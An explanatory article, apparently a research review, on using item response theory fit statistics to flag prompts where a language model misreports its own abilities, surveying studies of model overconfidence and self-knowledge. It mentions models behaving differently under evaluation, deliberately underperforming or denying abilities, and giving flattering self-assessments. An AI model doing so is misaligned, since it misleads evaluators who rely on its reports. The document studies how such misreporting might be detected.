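# Using Person-Fit and Item-Fit Statistics to Find Prompts Where an AI Model Misreports Its Abilities

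## What item response theory says about an unexpected answer

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that testing organisations use to score exams such as the Graduate Record Examination. An IRT model gives the probability that a test taker answers a question correctly, given the test taker's ability and the properties of the question. Psychometricians (statisticians who specialise in testing) use these probabilities to identify improbable answers, with two kinds of statistics. A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely one test taker's whole set of answers is. An item-fit statistic measures how far the answers to one question, across test takers, depart from the model's predictions.

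Researchers now also apply IRT to large language models, treating the model as the test taker and each prompt as a test question, which psychometricians call an item. Language models sometimes make false statements about what they can do, and fit statistics might help an evaluator with thousands of prompts choose which ones to check.

In an invented example, an evaluator shows a model six programming tasks and asks whether it can do each one before it attempts any of them. The model says no to the easiest task, reversing a string of text, yes to three harder ones, including a chess program, and no to the two hardest. These answers are its self-reports, and its success or failure when it tries each task is the measured result. If the model reverses the string correctly, its no was an underclaim, while a yes followed by failure would be an overclaim. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) collected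 similar real data on 1,140 Python tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*.

The "no" on the string task looks wrong because programmers have a sense of which tasks are easy. IRT instead estimates how easy each task is from a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per prompt. Each cell holds a 1 for a success or a yes, or a 0 for a failure or a no. Self-reports fill one matrix, and measured results fill another with the same rows and columns.

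### From ability to probability

The simplest IRT model in wide use bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The Rasch model describes each language model by a single number, its ability θ, and each prompt by a single number, its difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the cell holds a 1. Ability, θ, and difficulty, b, are on the same scale, in units called logits, and P depends only on the difference between them. P is one half when they are equal. Each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. If the cells hold self-reports, θ describes how much the model claims it can do, which may differ from how much it can do.

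If the model in the example has an ability of 1 and the string task has a difficulty of −2, the difference is 3 logits, and the probability of a yes is P = 1/(1 + exp(−3)) = 1/1.050, or 0.95. A no therefore has a probability of about 0.05, or one in 21. The residual is the observed answer, 0 for a no, minus the predicted probability of a yes, which gives 0 − 0.95 = −0.95. The table shows the rest of the row, next to a second model that also answered yes three times.

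| Task | Difficulty b | Probability of yes at θ = 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | −2 | 0.95 | no | yes |
| Sort a list of dates | −1 | 0.88 | yes | yes |
| Clean a messy spreadsheet | 0 | 0.73 | yes | yes |
| Write a chess program | 2 | 0.27 | yes | no |
| Write a small compiler | 3 | 0.12 | no | no |
| Repair a faulty database engine | 4 | 0.05 | no | no |

Under the Rasch model, the ability estimate depends only on the number of yeses. The best estimate is the θ at which the predicted probabilities add up to that number. Models A and B each said yes to three of the six tasks, and the six probabilities add up to 3 at θ = 1, so both models get an ability estimate of 1. Model A's answers are odd only in which tasks it accepted.

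The Rasch model treats all prompts as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, lifts that restriction by giving each prompt a discrimination a, which sets how sharply success rises around the point b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An item's discrimination, a, affects how surprising an answer is. When a = 1, the formula reduces to the Rasch model, and model A's "no" on the string task has a probability of 5%. With a = 0.5, the probability would be 18%, too high for the answer to merit much investigation. With a = 2, it would be 0.25%.

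For language models the evidence favours the 2PL. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted IRT models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and a statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight, meaning that the 2PL improved the fit by more than its extra parameters would by chance. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that the 2PL fitted better than the Rasch-type model on all 53 slices of its data, but this is weaker evidence because the 2PL contains the simpler model as a special case and so should fit at least as well almost every time. Richer IRT models, including one with a floor for lucky guesses, never beat the 2PL on the eight safety benchmarks under a standard criterion that penalises complexity.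 These results all come from answers to benchmark questions, and self-reports could behave differently.

An analyst estimates the item difficulties and discriminations from the answers of a set of reference models, then holds them fixed while examining the model in question. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026), a paper from the US testing organisation ETS, states that person-fit work conventionally assumes the item parameters are known and equal to their estimates. This assumption is much easier to justify with thousands of exam sheets than with a hundred or so language models.

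### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that a single ability, θ, can account for a model's chances on every prompt in the matrix, so two models with the same θ have the same probability on each prompt, however they differ otherwise. This is more plausible within a subject than across subjects, but it needs checking even there. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 language models 1,100 medical exam questions, 100 in each of 11 topics. Before fitting the 2PL, they ran a factor analysis on each topic to look for a common dimension behind correlated answers, and dropped the questions only weakly tied to it. They kept 645 of the 1,100 questions, including only 31 of the 100 on communication skills.

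Item response theory also assumes that answers are independent once ability is fixed, which psychometricians call local independence. If an analyst already knows θ, learning that the model answered yes to one prompt should not help predict its answer to the next. Two prompts about the same piece of code would probably violate this assumption, since a model that misreads the code will have trouble with both.

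Because of local independence, an analyst can multiply the probabilities along a row. The product of the six probabilities is 0.38 for model B and 0.007 for model A, which is about 55 times smaller. Under the Rasch model, this ratio is the same for any ability θ the two models share, because θ cancels out. The ratio depends only on the two tasks where the rows differ, the string task and the chess program. Their difficulties are 4 logits apart, and exp(4) is about 55. Person-fit statistics refine this comparison.

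The remaining assumption is that success becomes more likely as ability rises. A wrong answer key can break it, because the strongest models then give the right answer and are marked wrong. Luo and colleagues removed any question whose answers were negatively related to the common dimension. Self-reports can also break the assumption, because a stronger model might notice a trap in a prompt and answer no where a weaker model confidently answers yes. When any of the three assumptions fails, an answer can look improbable although nothing is wrong with it.

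### Where person fit came from

Researchers were looking for test records whose totals could not be trusted before IRT existed. *Diagnosing Person Misfit* (Rudner and Wright, 1995) traces the idea to Thurstone and Chave, who in 1929 wanted a rule for discarding the records of people who had done a task carelessly or had not read the instructions. In 1950 Guttman suggested that the pattern of a person's errors could reveal which correct answers were guesses. Sato's caution index of 1975 measured departures from a perfect ordering, in which everyone who answers a question favourably has a higher total than everyone who does not. The index ignored how far apart questions were in difficulty, so two equally hard questions answered in the "wrong" order raised it for no good reason. An IRT model takes that distance into account. If two prompts are 4 logits apart, swapping a right answer on the easier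 one with a wrong answer on the harder one makes the row of answers 55 times less likely, while a swap between equally hard prompts does not change the likelihood.

The problem took its modern form at ETS, where Levine and Rubin (1976) asked in *Measuring the Appropriateness of Multiple-Choice Test Scores* whether a student's pattern of answers can show that the score is a poor measure of that student's ability. In the journal version, Levine and Rubin (1979) tested several indicators on a simulation of the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the US college admission exam. The field became known as appropriateness measurement.

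Drasgow, Levine and Williams (1984), in *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices*, describe two steps: fit an IRT model to a large sample of presumably normal test takers, then measure how well each person's answers follow it. The method should catch scores that are too high because the test taker copied from a stronger neighbour or had memorised some answers. It should also catch scores that are too low because the test taker put the eleventh answer in the tenth space and stayed one space off after that, or read several easy questions creatively and reached well-reasoned answers that the key marks wrong. In such cases, test takers often get easy questions wrong and hard ones right. The creative readers illustrate a risk in using the method on language models, because their answers look aberrant even though they did nothing dishonest.

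Testing organisations still use person fit to look for fraud, and Sinharay lists other uses, such as finding careless answers in surveys. Meijer and Sijtsma (2001), in *Methodology Review*, concluded that detection rates depend on the type of misfit, test length and the test taker's ability. Rudner and Wright noted that removing the oddest answer sheets from a US national assessment barely changed its conclusions. Their result is a fair argument against using person fit to clean up averages, but it has little bearing on finding particular test takers whose answers need explaining.

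In the closest published test on language models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic to look for models they had instructed to behave differently under evaluation. They used safety benchmarks and did not include self-reports of ability.

### Rows, columns and cells

In all these uses, the testing organisation wants to know whether to trust a person's score, so the statistic adds up evidence along that person's row of the response matrix. Misfit can also appear in a column, when many models give odd answers to the same prompt, or in a single cell, when one model gives an odd answer to one prompt.

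Language models give unexpected patterns of answers even when they aren't reporting on themselves. In the medical test, codex-mini got 88.5% of the extremely easy questions right and 98.1% of the easy ones. A weaker model, codellama-7b-instruct-solidity, scored 9.6% on easy questions and 13.7% on medium ones, though formatting may explain part of that, since Luo and colleagues required a reply of exactly one letter. If either model had been asked about its abilities and answered truthfully, its self-reports would have looked inconsistent too.

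A row can also be false and fit perfectly. A model that answers yes to every prompt looks like a model of very high ability, and no single yes in its row is surprising. Uniform misreporting, which shifts all reports in the same direction, mostly changes the estimate of θ and leaves the pattern in order. Selective misreporting, which affects only some prompts, can disturb the pattern, but this depends on its direction. Rudner and Wright point out that the unexpected answers of high scorers are bound to be failures and those of low scorers successes. Similarly, if a model claims it can do nearly everything, only its denials can be unexpected, so its overclaims don't stand out.

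A column can misfit because of the prompt itself. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested translated versions of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, for differential item functioning (DIF), which means that a prompt is easier or harder in one condition than in another at equal ability. Relative to English, 21% of the questions showed significant DIF in Spanish and 69% in Swahili. This misfit comes from the prompts and their translations rather than from any particular model.

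A misreport occurs in a single cell, which is one model's answer to one task. The evaluator wants to know whether this model's answer to the string task is false. Person-fit statistics describe the model across all tasks, and item-fit statistics describe the task across all models, so neither can settle whether that one answer is false. This is the central difficulty of using fit statistics to find misreports.

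Winsteps, a program for Rasch analysis, already prints information about cells. Its documentation describes *Table 6.4 Person most-misfitting response strings* for rows, *Table 10.4 Item most-misfitting response strings* for columns, and *Table 6.6 Person most-unexpected response list* for single answers, ranked by the size of their standardised residuals. Such a list can be hard to interpret. In Linacre's sample output for Table 6.6, where rows are children and columns are activities, two of the four most unexpected answers are for the same activity, "watch a rat", on which two different children scored 2 where the Rasch model predicted 0.07. Both children may have unusual tastes, or the item may not belong on the scale, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which.

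Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data*, model unusual test takers and unusual questions together. They studied a licensing exam with leaked questions and observed that most earlier methods look for either the cheaters or the leaked questions, often with some clean questions known in advance. Their method gives each test taker a switch ξ and each question a switch η, both 0 or 1, and writes the log-odds of a correct answer as θ − b + ξηδ. The bonus δ applies only when a test taker with inside knowledge answers a leaked question. They note that δ may be negative in other applications, which would suit underclaims. However, the method assumes that every flagged test taker deviates on every flagged question, which fits cheaters who share one leaked list better than an AI model that underclaims on a few prompts peculiar to itself.

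A single cell also provides very little evidence, because it usually holds one yes or no, while a person-fit statistic can draw on hundreds of answers in a long row. If a model answered 1,000 prompts that were each as easy for it as the string task is for model A, the Rasch model would predict about 47 noes. Model A's no could be one of those, and we can find out by having it reverse the string.

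## How well language models report their own abilities

Language models often misjudge their own abilities, mostly without any sign of intent, so an evaluator can learn little from a flagged self-report without knowing what ordinary misreporting looks like. Researchers study this as metacognition, or knowledge about one's own knowledge. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the research as sparse and finds little agreement on how to measure the ability.

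A model can overstate or understate its abilities uniformly across tasks, or it can incorrectly rank which tasks are harder for it. Only ranking errors are likely to show up as misfit.

### Most models claim too much

Barkan and colleagues showed Llama, GPT and Claude models each of 1,140 Python tasks and asked for the percentage chance of solving it in one attempt. They warned the models in the prompt that failing after a positive prediction would be a very serious mistake. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task first and report the result. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models overestimated less, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

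Feedback only partly corrected the models' overconfidence. In a second experiment, the models saw nine coding contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. Each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve any given task. The models learned the outcome of every contract they accepted, yet on the ninth all of them still put their average chance of success above 50%. Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, but they became only slightly better at telling which ones they could solve. The models' decisions to accept or decline were also quite consistent with the chances they had stated, which suggests that the false reports were mistakes rather than deliberate.

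Working on a task did not reliably correct the estimate either. Ten models worked on 499 software repair tasks and gave a new prediction after every tool call, such as running a command. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models gained confidence even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they solved. Only four of the ten models separated their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step.

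Some of the strongest recent models underestimate their own accuracy, at least on questions about images. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models to predict how many of 100 new questions of one kind, such as counting objects or reading charts, they would get right. Of the 26 open models analyzed, 23 predicted too high, and the average prediction was 84% against an actual 72%. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted 12 and 18 percentage points below their actual accuracy. Underclaiming by a strong model may therefore not be unusual.

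Errors of this size imply many false reports, even without deliberate misreporting. Suppose a model answers yes to 84% of prompts and succeeds on 72%. If it answers yes to every prompt it can do, the only false reports are the 12% of prompts that it overclaims. If its answers are unrelated to its successes, it overclaims on 0.84 × 0.28, or 24%, and underclaims on 0.16 × 0.72, or 12%, so about 35% of its reports are false. On 1,000 prompts, that is between 120 and 350 false reports.

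### Telling easy tasks from hard ones

A model's place in that range depends on how well it separates the tasks it can do from the ones it can't. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested on Python tasks scored above 0.5.

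The published data closest to a self-report matrix are in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026). Moran and Whiting asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer items from six benchmarks. For a few representative models, they repeated the question 20 times and used the share of yeses to predict success, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.73. The average of all the models' yes-or-no reports predicted a model's success better than its own share of yeses in six of seven cases. On SQuAD, a benchmark of factual questions, Claude 3 Haiku's own reports predicted its successes with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average report.

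Kim and Moon found an even wider gap when they compared kinds of visual task in pairs. The open models' predictions identified the kind on which the model was less accurate in 52% of cases, close to chance, while the other models' average accuracy identified it in 94%. When asked directly which of two kinds they would do better on, models chose correctly only 42% of the time. A model can predict its overall accuracy well and still misjudge where it is weakest. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% on average and reached 87%, but it expected to do worst on finding details in high-resolution images, which was one of its best kinds, at 94%. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model whose predictions beat the other models' average accuracy, by 85% to 70%.

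Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, report that models' difficulty ratings for exam questions predicted the models' own errors barely better than chance. This is weaker evidence about self-reports, because the models were rating difficulty for students and could see the correct answers.

Training and feedback seem to correct a model's overall estimate of its accuracy more easily than its ranking of the tasks it does better or worse on. Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. The models' predictions were 13 to 16 points too high before training and within about 2 points afterwards. But when comparing two kinds of task, the trained models identified the one they did better on in only 48 to 68% of pairs. Similarly, the models that profited in the contract experiment learned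 to accept fewer contracts but barely improved at choosing which ones to accept.

### A shared picture of what is hard

Other models' data predict a model's self-reports so well because models largely agree about which tasks look hard. Moran and Whiting assumed that a model answers yes when a hidden continuous signal passes a threshold, and looked for common factors behind the signals of different models. On SQuAD, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in the reports, and the models differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The Rasch model has a similar structure, so an IRT model should fit self-reports on factual questions fairly well. On the mathematics benchmarks, no single factor stood out, so the assumption of one underlying ability looks doubtful there.

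A prompt's difficulty in the self-reports can differ from its difficulty in the results. Moran and Whiting found a correlation of 0.59 between the main factor in the reports and the main factor in the successes across all SQuAD questions. The correlation fell to 0.23 after they removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed. They suggest that the reports depend on surface cues such as length and vocabulary. If so, the difficulties that an analyst estimates from a matrix of self-reports reflect how hard the prompts appear to language models, and one model's reports may differ from the others' because they are correct.

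Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's self-report contains information specific to that model. They ran nine evaluations on nine models, three of which were run both with and without reasoning, making twelve entries. Eight of the evaluations concern conduct, such as giving in to a user's pushback, cheating for points or lying under pressure. The ninth measures ability as the share of correct answers in each subject of MMLU. For each condition, such as one MMLU subject, the researchers measured how often a model showed the behavior or answered correctly, and asked the model to predict that rate. They then asked the same question about capable AI agents in general instead of "you", and also predicted each model's rates from the other models without consulting it. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured rates.

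| Basis of the prediction | Mean over nine evaluations | MMLU accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own report, given a description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Model's own report, shown the exact questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Same question about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, shown the exact questions | +0.35 | +0.62 |
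| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Seeing the exact questions helped a good deal, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance. The models seem to answer questions about themselves using a general idea of how AI systems behave.

The average of +0.04 doesn't show how well models report their abilities, because most of the evaluations it covers measure something else and the models saw only a description. When a model had seen the MMLU questions, its report correlated with accuracy at +0.43, which is useful but wasn't specific to the model.

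The test also gave models little model-specific performance to report. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that belongs to the individual model as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r were 0.88 and c were 0.90, the share would be 1 − 0.956, or about 4%. They found roughly this share for MMLU accuracy, but up to 97% on an evaluation of whether models break company policy. When the share is this small, even a model with excellent self-knowledge could hardly have shown it on this test.

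The 4% applies to whole subjects, each measured with 20 questions, and averaging over questions hides quirks on single prompts. Of the 1,140 Python tasks used by Barkan and colleagues, all the models originally tested succeeded on 271 and all failed on 193, so their results differed on the other 676. Some of those differences come from general ability, which θ already captures, and some from luck in a single attempt. The rest is what a model could know about itself that other models' results could not reveal. Nobody has yet measured how large this part is for single prompts.

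Moran and Whiting looked for self-knowledge in language models by comparing them two at a time. When one model predicted that it could answer a question and another predicted that it could not, they checked whether the first did better. On SQuAD, the rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in success was 0.037 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. On one mathematics benchmark, the correlation remained among such models, but mainly when reasoning models were compared with others, because the reasoning models often solved the problem while answering whether they could.

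The one consistent effect of naming the model in the question is a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, Blandfort and Pawar found that models given a description of the evaluation estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. On MMLU accuracy, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own to be 7 points higher. Those estimates were still 8 points below their real accuracy, but once the models saw the questions, they overestimated it by 7 points. Whether a model overclaims or underclaims can thus depend on how much of the task the evaluator shows it.

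### When self-reports carry more information

How well models report their abilities also depends on what they are asked to rate. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, then rate their confidence, the effort each question took, their ability to answer it, and other qualities. The best single rating, usually effort or ability, outperformed confidence by about 7 to 10 AUROC points on average. Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings.

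These ratings came after the answer, so they may draw on the attempt itself. In a further test, models could decline hard questions before answering. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it got 32.2% of the questions it answered right, rising to 35.2% if it first reflected on its confidence and 39.4% if it first reflected on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved under any instruction, from 52.4% to 53.2% at most. Some of what looks like a lack of self-knowledge is therefore models choosing poorly which questions to answer, though how much varies by model.

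*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models' self-reports predict their conduct under some conditions. The researchers asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific behaviour, then tested that behaviour in the same conversation. Across three tasks, the reports correlated with behaviour at +0.40 on average, about as well as people's stated intentions predict what they do. When the report and the test were in separate conversations, the correlation fell from +0.67 to +0.53 on an honesty task, which measured how models handled their own confidence, and from +0.47 to −0.07 on a task about going along with others' opinions. Only two of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive link overall. The models that lost it had apparently been following what they had just written, so a self-report can match behaviour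 in the same conversation without predicting behaviour in others.

Models can also describe themselves consistently but inaccurately. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about typical chatbot behaviour, such as needless refusals and disclaimers, and gave it to 25 models 30 times each. The answers formed five stable scales with very high internal reliability, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. An IRT model could fit those answers very well by the usual checks and still be almost useless for predicting behaviour.

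Some evidence suggests that models hold more information about themselves than their reports contain. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports and tested whether models could use their own confidence when choosing what to do. Leading models released since early 2024 showed a limited but growing ability to do so. Kim and Moon had models answer five questions of each kind and averaged the probability that each model assigned to its own answers. After removing what the other models' average accuracy could explain, they found that this measure had a correlation of +0.26 with a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. The correlation for the model's stated predictions was +0.12, which is not clearly different from zero.

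### What a flag has to beat

Misreports that many models share are hard to find with any method that looks for rare departures from a pattern, because the false reports become part of the pattern. Suppose a prompt looks easier than it is, so that 90% of the reference models say they can do it but only 40% succeed. At least 50 of every 90 yeses are then false. An IRT model fitted to these self-reports will treat the prompt as easy and give a typical model a 0.90 probability of saying yes. A false yes then has a residual of only 0.10, while a correct no has a residual of −0.90. The statistic would therefore miss the models that overclaimed and flag a model that correctly said no.

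Comparing reports with measured results avoids this problem, but it also allows a simpler method. If other models' results predict what a model can do, an evaluator can flag every report that contradicts the prediction, without using a person-fit statistic. For example, if nearly every other model can reverse a string, that alone makes model A's claim that it can't worth checking. A model-specific flag is useful only if it finds false reports that this rule misses or raises fewer false alarms.

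Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's own report added little once the other models' behaviour was known. Reports based on a description added nothing detectable. Reports based on the exact questions had a partial correlation of +0.12, mostly from the evaluations of demographic bias and of caving in to pushback. These were ordinary reports, though, and a model that deliberately underperforms or denies particular abilities could depart much more sharply from the pattern shared across models. Blandfort and Pawar note that their tests could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

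## Pairing each self-report with a measured result

To find out whether a fit statistic works better than a prediction from other models' results, an evaluator needs to record, for each model and prompt, whether the model says it can do the task and whether it succeeds. Collecting both takes care, because the way the evaluator asks can create a gap between them.

### Collecting the two answers

The report and the attempt should come from separate conversations. A model that has already attempted a task can judge the finished work instead of its ability, and a model that has just said it can't do a task may act on that answer when given the task. Barkan and colleagues used two unrelated prompts for each Python task, and the prompt asking for a prediction told the model not to solve the problem. They also had to switch off hidden reasoning, which they consider a significant limitation of this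 design. Tasks that take many tool calls avoid this limitation, because a model can't finish them while composing its report.

The question should also describe the conditions of the attempt. "Can you do this?" doesn't specify whether the model may run code, search the web or try five times. A model that answers yes assuming these are allowed will appear to overclaim if the attempt allows none of them.

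The evaluator should use the same wording for every prompt. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that ratings of effort predicted failure best on tasks that need reasoning, while ratings of ability and confidence predicted it best on tasks that depend on recall. Asking about effort on some prompts and confidence on others would therefore make the prompts differ for reasons unrelated to misreporting. The format seems to matter less, since the ratings changed little when the researchers replaced the numbers with words.

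Both the self-report and the test need repeating. Defays (2025), in *From a Measure of Confidence to a Measure of the Level of Knowledge*, asked people twice how confident they were in their answers and found that one person's ratings could vary greatly. Suppose a model's self-report on a prompt is "yes" 70% of the time, and 70% of its attempts succeed. A single report and a single attempt will disagree 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). With 20 reports and 20 attempts, the evaluator can compare two rates, each with a standard error of about 0.10. The cells then hold rates instead of ones and zeros, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) develops an IRT model that accepts probabilities alongside binary answers. However, 20 attempts by one model only make one cell more precise, and the number of test takers stays the same.

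Refusals need their own code. If a model declines to discuss a chemistry prompt it could easily answer, recording the refusal as a "no" creates an underclaim on an easy prompt, which is exactly the kind of response person-fit statistics are designed to detect. A refusal during the attempt shouldn't be recorded as a failure either. Refusals can also depend on settings. Blandfort and Pawar report that Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its own conduct with reasoning on and refused the same question with reasoning off.

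Models may also answer "it depends" when given the option. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values they prioritized, then gave them dilemmas in which those values conflicted. When the first question offered neutral answers, models chose them between 48% and 100% of the time. Excluding those answers raised the correlation between the priorities models stated and those they acted on, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for one Llama model. When the dilemmas offered neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. These results concern values rather than abilities, but they suggest letting a model stay undecided in its self-report while scoring its attempt strictly. The evaluator should then publish how many reports were excluded, because discarding undecided ones can make a model look more self-aware than it is.

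A more thorough way to handle such answers would be to fit two Rasch models, one to predict whether the AI answers at all and another to predict whether the answer is yes. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2019) reanalyses an FBI study in which 169 examiners compared pairs of fingerprints. Of 17,121 responses, 4,907 were inconclusive, and the examiners' estimated proficiency depended on whether the analysts treated these as missing or as wrong. The paper therefore also models each response as a series of decisions, with a separate Rasch model for each decision.

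The evaluator should keep the exact input and settings with every answer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes a format that stores the original test question separately from the text the model received and also records the model's configuration. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, and each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models. OpenEval could supply measured results for reference models, but an evaluator would still have to collect the self-reports.

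### Ten prompts and three sets of reports

A small invented dataset helps to compare ways of analysing the pairs. Ten prompts have known Rasch difficulties, from −2.25 to 2.25 in steps of 0.5. One model solves the five easiest and fails the five hardest, so its ability is θ = 0. The last three columns show alternative sets of reports this model might give, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Prompt | Difficulty b | Predicted success at θ = 0 | Measured result | Reports A | Reports B | Reports C |
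|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.25 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.75 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.25 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.75 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In set A, the model underclaims on prompt 1 and overclaims on prompt 6. In set B, it underclaims on prompts 1 and 2 and overclaims on 6 and 7. Both sets have the right number of yeses, but some are on the wrong prompts. In set C, the model overclaims on prompts 6 to 8 and never underclaims, so it seems to shift all its reports towards yes.

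### Analysing the reports alone

The simplest analysis fits an IRT model to the self-reports and ignores the measured results. The analyst estimates how much each model claims it can do and how hard each prompt appears to be, then looks for rows where the self-reports don't follow the order of difficulty. Sets A and B might stand out, because the model says it can't do the easiest prompt but says it can do harder ones.

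Set C's eight yeses fall on the eight easiest prompts, so it looks like an honest report from a model with an ability of about 1.9. The matrix of reports doesn't show whether any report is true, and a larger matrix wouldn't either. This analysis can therefore pick out strange patterns for further checks, but it can't measure inaccuracy.

### Testing reports against measured ability

An analyst can estimate ability and difficulty from measured results, then compare the model's reports with the predicted chances of success. Set C looks suspicious under this comparison, because the predicted chances add up to five yeses and the model gave eight. The model doesn't need to attempt every prompt. If the analyst already has difficulty estimates from reference models, the model could attempt 200 of 1,000 prompts, and the analyst could use its estimated θ to predict results on the other 800. This would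 help most when attempts take much more time or compute than reports.

Tiffin and Paton (2019), in *Does 'online confidence' predict application success and later academic performance*, provide a large precedent from human testing. They studied 56,785 candidates for UK medical schools, who rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each question in one part of an aptitude test. They used the 2PL model to estimate each candidate's log-odds of answering each question correctly, then correlated these estimates with the candidate's ratings. The average correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.32 across ethnic groups, where 1 would be a perfect match, so ratings generally followed the predictions only loosely.

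Before computing the correlation, Tiffin and Paton standardised each candidate's ratings, which removes any general tendency to sound confident. The score therefore shows only whether a person is more confident on the questions they answer better, and general overclaiming of the kind in set C has little effect on it. They also had to exclude the roughly 10% of candidates who gave the same rating throughout, because the correlation is undefined when ratings don't vary. A language model that says yes to every prompt would be excluded for the same reason, even though an evaluator would want to catch it.

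Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, applied the same idea to 20 language models and 100 medical questions. They estimated abilities and difficulties with the Rasch model, then showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was wrong. For each question they compared the stated probability of error, c, with the Rasch probability of error, e, using the cross-entropy:

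−[e ln(c) + (1 − e) ln(1 − c)]

The average over all questions is the model's alignment error, and lower is better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fairly similar abilities, 1.68 and 1.45, but their alignment errors were 1.06 and 4.13. When Chen and colleagues told Gemini the average probability of error on each question across models, its alignment error fell to 1.59, which removed most of the gap with GPT-5.

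The cross-entropy exaggerates some differences. If the Rasch probability of error is 0.3, a stated probability of 1% scores about 1.4 and one of 0.01% scores about 2.8, though both mean that the answer is almost certainly right. The cross-entropy also doesn't fall to zero when the stated and Rasch probabilities agree. A perfect report scores 0.69 on a question the model has an even chance of getting right and 0.33 on one where that chance is 90%, so a model's score depends partly on how many questions lie near its ability. The Rasch estimates have a weakness too. To get enough test takers, Chen and colleagues counted each model five times, once for each of five prompting methods, and five versions of one model probably make many of the same mistakes.

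Any comparison with predicted success has a deeper limitation, because the prediction can be wrong for a particular model. If a model can't reverse strings because of a quirk in how it processes letters, its accurate report that it can't will look like an underclaim if the prediction was that it would succeed.

### When an honest model says yes

To test reports against predicted success, the analyst also needs to know how the model turns its chance of success into a yes or a no. Suppose two honest models each have an ability of 0 and a good idea of how hard the ten prompts are. One says yes whenever it is more likely than not to succeed, so it reports 1111100000 every time. The other says yes to each prompt with a probability equal to its chance of success. It says no to the easiest prompt about one time in ten and reports 1111100000 only 5% of the time. On average, its reports differ from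 that pattern on 2.4 of the ten prompts.

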